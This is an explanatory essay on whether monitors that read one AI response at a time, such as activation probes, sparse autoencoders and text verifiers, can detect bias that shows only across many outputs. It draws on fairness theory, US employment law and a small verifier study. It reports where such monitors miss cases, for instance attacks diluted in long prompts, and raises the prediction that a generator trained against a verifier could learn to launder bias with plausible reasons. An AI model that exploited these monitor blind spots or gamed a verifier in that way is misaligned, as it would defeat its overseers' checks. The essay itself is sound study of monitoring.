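# Can monitors that read one AI response at a time detect bias across populations?

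## What a response-level monitor reads, and an example of bias it may miss

A response-level monitor scores a language model's responses one at a time, without comparing them with each other. Some monitors read the text, while others read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the text. Developers use them mostly to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, where a single conversation usually contains enough information to tell whether something has gone wrong.

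Bias against a group of people is often population-level bias, meaning a difference between groups in rates, errors or treatment that exists only across many cases. For example, an employer that invites 30% of one group of applicants to interview and 24% of another may be treating the second group unfairly, but no single applicant's letter would show the difference. How much of this bias a monitor of single responses can detect depends partly on what information the monitor has.

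### From prompt to response

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most activation monitors read it at one layer or a few. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model called Beam, in which the vector for one token at one layer has 5,120 entries, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about five million numbers per layer.

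After the last layer, the model turns the vector of the latest token into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token until the response is complete. Suppose the model is writing a letter to an applicant, the next token can only be "invite" or "decline", and the logit of "decline" is higher by 0.2. The chance of "invite" is then 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 45%. A hundred runs on the same prompt would produce about 45 invitations and 55 refusals.

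The applicant sees only one sampled decision. A monitor with access to the model's activations could in principle recover the 45% probability of "invite", which a reader of the letter cannot do. But this works only if the decision is still open when the model reaches the deciding word. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the decision may be fixed many tokens earlier, and the probability of "invite" at the deciding word will then be close to 0 or 1, however often the model would invite the applicant across repeated runs.

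### Probes, features and thresholds

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the usual recipe. They start with texts that carry a label, 1 for a cyberattack request and 0 for a harmless one. They run each text through the language model, record the activation vectors at one layer near the middle, and fit the probe to predict the labels. The language model itself does not change. In a linear probe, the simplest kind, the fitted part consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of the activation vector x, and a constant b. The score is

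s = σ(w·x + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty of −log s on each text with label 1 and −log(1 − s) on each text with label 0, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The trained w gives a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far an activation lies along it. The operator then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any text that scores above it.

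A text has many tokens, so the operator also has to decide how to combine their scores, and this choice can greatly affect the monitor's error rates. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens barely raised the average. A version that took the highest point of a moving average missed under 2% of them, but it raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average.

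Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to name the property in advance and supply labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a common version, an encoder computes f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣf(i), where the second term pushes most entries of f, called features, to zero. Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the texts on which its value is large. One feature might respond to hospital work, and another to apologies.

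A monitor can watch a feature directly, or it can feed features to a probe instead of raw activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends probes on features when computing power is limited at run time, because they outperformed probes on raw activations. The dictionary may not be necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons of the monitored model to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

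Reports on how well these detectors work often give two numbers. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful cases but also raises this rate. The AUC (often written AUROC), which doesn't depend on any one threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

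A monitor can have a high AUC and still miss many cases when its false positive rate is kept low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. Their best probe had a mean AUC above 0.95 on the development data. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them along with 99 ordinary ones.

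What a probe detects also depends on how much text each training label covers. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes that were identical except that one learned from a label on every chunk of a conversation, meaning a single request, action or explanation, and the other from one label for the whole conversation. They scored both with a variant of AUC that counts only false positive rates up to 10% and keeps 0.5 as chance. In one pair, the probe trained on chunk labels was better at picking out harmful requests, scoring 0.900 against 0.641. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The other pairs showed the same pattern. No label in the experiment covered more than one conversation, and detecting misuse would not require one that did.

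### Why developers use probes

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a few multiplications per token, while a second language model has to process the whole text again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues reported that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

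Google DeepMind has since deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, its main language model. In the tests that informed the deployment, Kramár and colleagues found their chosen probe more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language-model classifier. The probe's weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. These probes read the user's prompt, not the response.

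Anthropic's system also monitors each response as the model writes it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply a linear probe at every token and pass suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and it needed a fortieth of the computation of their earlier single-classifier design. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the monitoring of the company's internal traffic, with a model-based reviewer and investigating agents above them.

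Alfano and colleagues at the company Reflection AI report the most recent figures, for a probe that is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. When the probe ran on its own graphics processor, it slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6%.

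The comparison slightly favors the probe, which was trained on over a million labelled chunks of exactly this kind of material. The gap shrinks to 94.1% against 92.6% when counting whole conversations instead of chunks. On short, isolated requests, the text classifiers did better at low false positive rates. Still, a detector that reads only activations and needs little compute can clearly compete with a large model that reads the words, at least on the model it was trained for. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on the internal geometry of one specific version of a model, so an update may make it less accurate.

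### Two thousand letters

All of these systems look for something that a knowledgeable person could, with effort, recognise in one conversation. The following invented case is different. An employer has a language model read job applications and write each applicant a letter that offers an interview or rejects the application. One thousand applicants belong to group A and one thousand to group B. Some applications are strong, meaning the applicant could do the job, and the rest are weak. The counts below are averages, so some are fractions.

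| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 600 | 500 |
| Weak files | 400 | 500 |
| Share of strong files invited | 45% | 41.25% |
| Share of weak files invited | 7.5% | 6.75% |
| Invitations to strong applicants | 270 | 206.25 |
| Invitations to weak applicants | 30 | 33.75 |
| All invitations | 300 | 240 |

Every letter is polite, and every refusal gives a plausible reason.

Group B receives 60 fewer invitations than group A. If the model had invited group B's strong and weak applicants at group A's rates, it would have invited 225 strong and 37.5 weak applicants, or 262.5 in total. So 37.5 of the missing invitations reflect the smaller number of strong files in group B, and the other 22.5 reflect lower invitation rates for files of the same strength. Whether the first part is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. The second part is harder to excuse, and the difference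 in rates is small, at less than four percentage points among strong applicants and less than one among weak ones.

When a strong applicant from group B is refused, a monitor that reads the letter finds no evidence of bias. The letter contains no slur and no remark about the group, and a fair recruiter could have given the same reason. The refusal itself is not suspicious either, because 55% of strong applicants from group A are also refused. About 294 strong applicants from group B are refused, compared with 275 at group A's rate, but the monitor cannot tell from the letters which applicants make up the difference of about 19.

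The activations contain information that the letter does not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system trained to translate activation vectors into words. Its descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that could be inferred from the context. A monitor could therefore plausibly tell from a single run that a file comes from group B, even if nothing in the letter suggests it. That would not show that the group affected the decision, because a model can carry the information and still write the same letter it would have written without it.

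The table could also result from very different processes within individual runs. The group signal might push the model slightly towards "decline" every time. If all strong files had the same chance of an invitation and one word determined the decision, a shift of about 0.15 in one logit would be enough to lower the rate from 45% to 41.25%. A good probe might detect this push, since it would be present in each run. Alternatively, the model might give no weight to the group but mark down career breaks, which might be more common among group B's strong files. The activations might then show the same reaction to a career break in either group, and the lower rate would appear only when someone counted the letters by group.

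Which of these could a monitor detect in one response: the applicant's group, the strength of the file, the chance of an invitation, the group's effect on that chance, or the 60 missing invitations?

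## Is bias a property of one output or of many?

People who disagree about whether a system is biased are often talking about different things. Suppose a strong applicant from group B receives a rejection letter and complains of bias. She might mean that the letter insulted her group. She might mean that the model would have invited her if she had belonged to group A. Or she might mean that the model invites 30% of group A and only 24% of group B. The first complaint is about a single output, the second is about the system's disposition (what it would do in other circumstances), and the third is about the distribution of its outputs. One complaint can be true when another is false, and each requires different evidence.

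### An output, a disposition or a distribution

The argument for finding bias in single outputs is that one output can harm its reader. A letter containing a slur harms the person who opens it, even if the model never writes another like it. Good statistics elsewhere don't repair that harm, so the employer could not defend the letter by showing that they invite group B more often than group A.

Less blatant text can fail in the same way. *The Bias That Lives in the Draft* (2026), one researcher's account of an experiment in screening short stories, describes a story in which Aisha and Mark both present figures at work. The narrator makes Aisha nervous and unconvincing, and the manager presses her for proof, while Mark states his numbers plainly and the meeting moves on. Nothing in the story explains the difference. A careful reader can object after reading only this text because, unlike a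 letter to one applicant, it contains both sides of the comparison.

Most refusals contain no such evidence, but they can still come from a biased disposition. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) imagines four evaluators who each reject Mary, an applicant to study mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O believes in equality but finds Mary less suitable, for reasons that would not hold up under questioning. MatGPT is a program that compares Mary with past students who succeeded, most of them men. Dr. R looks only at test scores and avoids any information about gender. All four could send the same letter, but they differ in how they get from Mary's file to a rejection, and therefore in what they would have done with another file.

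A disposition can also exist before it has affected anyone. A screening model that would mark down members of group B has that disposition on its first day, when nobody from group B has applied and there are no rates to compare.

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, tries to put this idea into a formula. Resnik treats bias as the influence of information that a system had before it met the specific case. For harmful bias, the formula compares two probability distributions over the system's outputs for the same input. P uses everything the system takes from the input, and Q leaves out whatever it ought not to use, such as the applicant's group. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

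D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) · ln(P(o)/Q(o)), with the sum running over the possible outputs o.

The divergence, D, is zero when the two distributions are the same. Resnik then takes the inverse, 1/D. The inverse makes sense in Resnik's simpler definition of bias in general, where a system is more biased the less its output depends on its input. For harmful bias it seems to be a mistake, since a system that ignored the group completely would get an infinite bias score. D itself fits the stated idea of harmful bias better.

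Suppose that a strong applicant from group B has a 41.25% chance of an invitation and would have a 45% chance without the group signal. The divergence is 0.4125 × ln(0.4125/0.45) + 0.5875 × ln(0.5875/0.55), or about 0.003, which is small but above zero. It is calculated for one applicant, without counting letters.

The dispositional account is harder to apply to Dr. R. Changing "woman" to "man" in Mary's file would not change the evaluation, because Dr. R never sees the word. Johnson argues that the evaluation could still be biased against women, if unequal access to test preparation explains both their lower scores and Dr. R's tendency to exclude them. A model that marks down applicants for career breaks raises the same difficulty. Whether an applicant's group affects how the model treats her depends partly on whether we imagine changing only the group named in her file, or also changing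 her career to one that a member of the other group would probably have had.

Someone who cares mainly about who gets interviews doesn't need to know the cause, because Group B receives 60 fewer invitations whether the model reacted to the group, to career breaks or to something else. This harm exists only in the total, and it can arise even when each output is acceptable on its own. For example, if a model writes hundreds of workplace stories and nearly always has a woman make the error, each story may be reasonable, but a person who reads them all still gets a distorted picture of who makes mistakes.

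### Systematic departures from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, a definition that could cover all three. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Courts sometimes err because of faulty evidence or poor judgment, and these errors are not bias if they follow no pattern. But if a judge assumes that defendants from one racial group are probably guilty, the errors become systematic.

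To apply the definition to the employer's letters, we have to choose a norm. If equally strong applicants should have equal chances, 22.5 of group B's 60 missing invitations depart from the norm. If both groups should have equal invitation rates, all 60 do. We also have to decide what is systematic. Refusing a strong applicant is a mistake in either group, and only the extra 3.75 percentage points in group B's refusal rate depend on the group.

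Kelly also distinguishes biased processes from biased outcomes. Public Discourse gives the example of a pollster who samples the country by interviewing a thousand people in one small Californian city. The process is biased, but the result is unbiased if the city happens to match the national population exactly. Parts and wholes can differ in the same way. Both lawyers in a trial are partial, but the trial may still produce a fair verdict because of how the procedure sets them against each other. The collection of workplace stories is biased although no single story needs to be. A monitor that scored only the parts could therefore flag a fair whole or miss a biased one.

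Johnson instead defines a bias as whatever leads a system to one conclusion when its evidence would fit several. Human vision, for example, assumes light comes from above, so people see some flat shaded circles as bumps and others as hollows. Johnson counts this as a bias, and usually a helpful one. By contrast, a person who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm, but few people would call that bias.

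Kelly (2025) argues in *In Defense of Bias* that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as choices between conclusions that the evidence leaves open. Kelly's account relies on distinguishing a pejorative sense of "bias" from a neutral one, partly to deal with counterexamples. Berker (2025) rejects that move in *Comments on Kelly*. Their disagreement about the word matters little for monitoring.

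In one of Johnson's comparisons, a chess player may think consciously about every move and still be surprised when an opponent complains that they always try to bring their queen out early. The player's mind represents each move but need not represent the habit. If a language model's bias is like this habit, its activations might contain no state representing "prefer group A" that a probe could learn to recognise. The bias would consist of many small steps that each look like ordinary processing of a file.

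### People, coins and rooms

Rates are easy to collect without knowing how a system works, and researchers have proposed many rules about which rates should be equal. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that a perfectly fair system can violate almost all of these rules.

Hedden imagines that each person randomly receives a weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then enters one of two rooms, also at random. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well. The table shows an example in which the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

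| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 of 0.75, 8 of 0.125 | 10 of 0.6, 10 of 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails people wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads people wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Heads predictions that come true | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

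The same number of coins land heads in each room, yet the algorithm predicts heads more often in room A and makes twice as many errors in room B. Room A's coins happen to be easier to predict because their labels are further from 0.5. This example violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collects from the literature. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. The example meets this requirement because a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in any room.

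This is a serious problem for anyone who defines bias as unequal rates, since the algorithm treats nobody differently because of their room. It is less of a problem for using unequal rates as evidence of bias. Hedden accepts that violating a fairness criterion can be some evidence of unfairness, and notes that race and gender, unlike the rooms, influence people's features.

The size of the groups matters too. In rooms of 20 people, random assignment will often produce a gap as large as 12 predictions of heads in one room and 10 in the other. With a thousand people in each room and the same mix of coins, a gap of 60% to 50% would occur only about once in 100,000 attempts. A large gap among thousands of applicants therefore suggests that the group is connected with something the system uses. It doesn't show what that is, or whether the system ought to use it.

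Hedden's argument is also mainly about predictions, while the screening model makes decisions. An employer could estimate every applicant's strength fairly and still apply an unfair rule about whom to invite.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They accept that Hedden's argument is correct but doubt that it applies to most machine learning. Anyone can estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a hiring model has no such record for one applicant, so it relies on data about other people. They argue that some of the criteria Hedden rejects could still be necessary for predictions of this kind, though they don't show that any particular criterion is.

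Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. People often defend calibration by saying that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and the definition of calibration doesn't specify which figure a decision-maker should use for Emily.

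Calibrating for more groups would help, but only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, because someone could always define a group made up of exactly the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever someone uses a group's rate to judge one member's case, such as using invitation rates alone to say what happened to a particular applicant.

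Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that an algorithm's statistics tell us much about what happens to people, and recommends looking at the organisation that uses the algorithm. For the employer, that would include whether a recruiter reviews the refusals before they go out.

### Treatment and impact in US law

US employment law also separates these kinds of bias, and courts have had to decide what each kind of evidence can prove. Sometimes one text is enough to prove a violation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers, with limited exceptions, to publish a job advertisement that states a preference for one race or sex, regardless of whom they later hire.

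Title VII also forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court asked whether the employer would have chosen differently if the employee's sex had been different, which is a question about the employer's disposition.

Disparate impact concerns the distribution of outcomes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the law also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended.

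Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would affect the group less.

Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb for the first step. Agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the screening example, the ratio is exactly four-fifths (24% divided by 30% is 0.80), so one fewer invitation to group B would put it below the threshold. The guidelines also allow agencies to act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, so a ratio of 0.80 could still count as adverse impact.

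The ratio doesn't separate the reasons for a gap. The employer could defend the part of the gap that comes from group B having fewer strong files by proving that strength measures ability to do the job, but this would not explain the other 22.5 missing invitations.

Fair overall results do not justify an unfair step either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that 23% of all Black candidates were promoted, compared with 14% of white candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed the Black candidates who had failed the test to sue, because Title VII protected each of them regardless of how many other Black candidates were promoted.

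The best-known attempt to use population statistics in a single case is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), which was decided under the Constitution, not Title VII. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, had been sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. After accounting for 39 nonracial factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but rejected McCleskey's claim 5–4, holding that he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

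Justice Brennan's dissent applied the group statistics to individual defendants more explicitly. According to the study, 6 of every 11 defendants (55%) sentenced to death for killing a white person would have escaped that sentence if the victim had been Black. Among defendants whose cases resembled McCleskey's in other respects, it was 20 of every 34 (59%). Choosing between the two figures is a reference class problem like Emily's, but on either one, the victim's race more likely than not decided the sentence. The same calculation for the refused strong applicants in group B gives 19 of 294, or about 6%, so even a court that accepted Brennan's reasoning would have little ground for saying that bias decided any one of those refusals.

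One of the majority's reasons was that a different jury decides each death sentence, so a statewide pattern is weak evidence about any one of them. This reason applies less well to language models, because a single model writes all of the employer's letters.

Employment law can handle such cases by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that statistics, together with other evidence, could prove that discrimination was a company's standard practice. Once the government has proved this, the court presumes that each rejected applicant was a victim, and the employer has to show a lawful reason for each rejection. The presumption does not identify who would have been hired without the discrimination.

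Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such cases the lowest priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close all pending charges that relied only on disparate impact, according to an internal memo reported by the Associated Press. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

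None of these steps changed Title VII, which lets workers bring their own suits. Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. An applicant from group B who complained about the invitation rates in 2026 would therefore probably have to rely on a private suit or state law.

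### A verifier that reads one story

*The Bias That Lives in the Draft* tests how well a monitor can detect subtle bias from single outputs. It is a small study by one person, published on a personal website. The author wanted a verifier, a model that checks another model's output, to recognise short stories whose narrator portrays characters unequally without a reason. The verifier reads text rather than activations, but like any response-level monitor, it sees only one output at a time.

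The author generated pairs of stories. In each pair, one version of a scene treated the characters evenly, and the other contained a targeted change, such as making one character act while the other follows and hesitates. The changes concerned gender, age, race and ethnicity, or class, and a language model checked the labels. At first the verifier had to pick the more biased story in each pair, but this was too easy because it could succeed by detecting which text had been edited. The author then trained it on about 500 single stories, each with a short written explanation followed by a yes-or-no verdict.

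There were several sets of test stories. The main set came from the same process as the training data, and another contained only subtle cases. A set of about 24 "hard negatives" should all pass, because the story justifies the differences they contain. In one, for example, a senior engineer takes the lead because she knows the old system. The table shows how three untrained alternatives did.

| | Biased stories caught | Unbiased stories passed | Hard negatives passed |
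|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, verdict only | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model, reasoning first | 100% | 24% | 21% |
| Larger model from another family, reasoning first | 78% | 43% | 62.5% |

The base model rarely called a story biased, so it judged every unbiased story correctly but was only 73% accurate on the main set. When it reasoned first, it called nearly every story biased. The trained verifier was 90% to 94% accurate on the main, subtle and other held-out stories, with similar accuracy on biased and unbiased ones.

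Those scores could mean only that the verifier had learned to recognise the author's editing process. A further test used 52 stories from outside that process, half of them biased, which the author wrote or adapted from existing bias benchmarks. The trained verifier passed all the plainly fair stories and 81.8% of the hard negatives. The larger model matched it on the hard negatives, identified more of the biased stories and had slightly higher overall accuracy. The trained verifier was right only half the time on subtle differences in how a narrator judges two characters' mistakes.

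With so few stories, differences of this size could be due to chance. The adapted stories were also relatively explicit, which probably helped the larger model. Still, the trained verifier's performance did not fall sharply on unfamiliar text, so it had learned more than its author's editing habits. The experiment suggests that a small model can learn to spot some unjustified portrayals in single stories.

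The paper's more important conclusion from the hard negatives is that verdicts on single stories can't show whether a generator gives errors to women more often than to men. Suppose Aisha's report really does contain transposed figures and her manager checks it closely. The correct verdict is "not biased", because the manager is reacting to her work. Now suppose one generator makes a woman commit the error in every story, another gives the error to men and women equally often, and both always include a good reason for the criticism. A perfect verifier would judge every story from both generators "not biased", so no statistic computed from the verdicts could tell the two apart.

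The argument is sound, given the author's rule that a reason inside the story excuses unequal treatment. But it assumes that the monitor records only its verdict. If the monitor also recorded who made the error in each story, those records could be counted across stories.

The author also predicts that using such a verifier to train a generator would make matters worse, because the generator would learn to supply reasons for its biased casting and the verifier would act as an "efficient launderer" of bias. This is plausible, but the author has not tested it. The generator could also lower its penalty by dropping the stereotyped roles, and it would probably learn whichever is easier.

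The author also describes a weakness of counting. If users ask for stories about racial profiling in shops, a faithful generator will often make the profiled customer a person of colour. Another generator might do so even when nobody mentioned profiling. A raw count of roles could be the same for both, although only the second has a biased default. To tell them apart, the counter has to know what users requested.

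### Harms sorted by level

The table sorts some common complaints about language models by where the harm lies and what someone would need in order to establish it.

| Complaint | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A slur or insult aimed at a group | Output | The text and its context |
| A false statement about a group | Output | The text and the facts |
| Unequal portrayal that the story doesn't justify | Output | The whole story |
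| A refusal that depended on the applicant's group | Disposition | The chance of an invitation with the group signal changed |
| Harsher judgments of people who write in a dialect | Disposition | Judgments of the same content in both dialects |
| Fewer invitations for one group | Distribution | Decisions counted by group |
| More wrongful refusals for one group | Distribution | Decisions counted by group, and who was truly qualified |
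| Women repeatedly cast as the one who errs | Distribution | Roles counted across stories, with the prompts |

A small change in the wording of a complaint can change whether it concerns one output, the distribution of many outputs, or the model's disposition. Resnik points out that "nurse" appears far more often with "she" than with "he" in the text that models learn from. One story about a female nurse is unobjectionable, but if a model makes almost every nurse a woman, the complaint concerns the distribution. If it infers that a woman at a party is a nurse but would not infer this about a man, the complaint concerns its disposition. If it writes that men cannot be nurses, the complaint concerns that single output.

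The 22.5 missing invitations that file strength cannot explain are also hard to attribute to particular applicants, because who lost out depends on what the model reacts to. If it reacts to the group signal, each affected applicant in group B has a lower chance of an invitation than she would have had in group A, and the missing invitations are the sum of those losses. If it marks down career breaks, the same number of invitations may be missing, but applicants from group B with unbroken careers have lost nothing, and applicants from group A who took a break have lost as much as those in group B who did the same.

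## Fairness criteria and the theorems that set them against each other

Testing a complaint that a model treats group B unfairly requires a precise definition of fair treatment. Researchers have proposed many, and most of their debate concerns versions of five: demographic parity, equalized odds, calibration within groups, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. A system can satisfy one and violate another, and several theorems prove that this is often unavoidable.

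In the employer's case, let D be the model's decision (1 for an invitation, 0 for a refusal), G the applicant's group, and Y the true outcome (1 if the applicant could do the job, 0 if not). Then P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the model invites a member of group A.

### Five definitions

Demographic parity requires the same invitation rate in both groups:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

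The employer's letters fail this test because the rates are 30% and 24%. Hardt, Price and Srebro raise two objections to the test in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). An employer could pass by inviting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it invited the same share of each group. Also, an employer who invited exactly the qualified people would fail if the groups contained different shares of them.

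They propose equalized odds instead, which compares people who have the same true outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Strong applicants must have the same chance in both groups, and so must weak applicants. The letters also fail this test, but by a smaller margin. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires equal chances only for strong applicants.

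Calibration within groups, which the labels on Hedden's coins satisfied, applies to systems that give each person a score S between 0 and 1:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s.

The screening model outputs decisions instead of scores, so the closest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires the same share of invited applicants to be strong in each group. That share is 90% in group A (270 of 300) and about 86% in group B (206.25 of 240).

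The other two criteria concern individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require similar people to receive similar decisions. They assume a measure d(x, x′) of how different two people are for the task at hand. For a yes-or-no decision, one version of their rule is

|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

Suppose two strong applicants have invitation chances of 45% and 41.25%. The difference of 0.0375 breaks the rule if the measure puts the applicants 0.02 apart, but is acceptable if it puts them 0.05 apart. Because the result depends on the measure, Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. A model can pass without making sensible decisions, for example by giving every applicant a 27% chance.

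Counterfactual fairness comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair to a person if it would have had the same probability had they belonged to another group. For an applicant from group B with file x,

P(D[G→A] = 1 | x, G = B) = P(D[G→B] = 1 | x, G = B),

where D[G→A] is the decision she would have received as a member of group A. Calculating this requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each factor affects the others, including unobserved ones such as ability. The analyst infers the applicant's unobserved factors from her file, changes her group in the equations, and recalculates everything that her group affects, which may include the file.

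Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race. In the counterfactual, the driver's race changes, the colour of the car may change with it, and the driver's aggressiveness stays the same. The same method would settle whether a counterfactual that changes an applicant's group should also change her career breaks, but only for people who accept the causal model.

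### The information each criterion needs

The table compares what someone must know to check each criterion with what a monitor can get from one response.

| Criterion | Needed to check it | What a response-level monitor has |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions and groups across a population | One decision, and sometimes the group |
| Equalized odds | Decisions, groups and true outcomes across a population | One decision, and sometimes the group |
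| Calibration within groups | Scores, groups and true outcomes across a population | One score if the model produces one, and sometimes the group |
| Individual fairness | Decision probabilities for pairs of people, and a similarity measure | At best, one person's decision probability |
| Counterfactual fairness | The person's file and group, the decision rule and a causal model | One file and decision, and sometimes the group |

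For every criterion in the table, a monitor that reads one response at a time lacks information it needs. Reading more responses would supply a population but not the true outcomes. An employer rarely learns whether a refused applicant could have done the job, so even a complete archive of letters may not be enough to check equalized odds.

Group labels are often missing too. *PopResume* (2026), an audit of AI résumé screening, notes that real résumé datasets usually omit applicants' demographics for privacy reasons. A probe could predict a person's group from the model's activations, but it would probably make most of its mistakes on people who are unusual for their group, and the model may treat those people differently from other members of the group.

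A monitor could also use the distance between the model's activations for two applicants as the similarity measure. This would be circular, because the distance would reflect whatever the model had learned about the groups, including any bias. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) warns that bias measured in embeddings, the vectors that stand for words or sentences inside a model, can be weakly and unreliably related to bias in the application.

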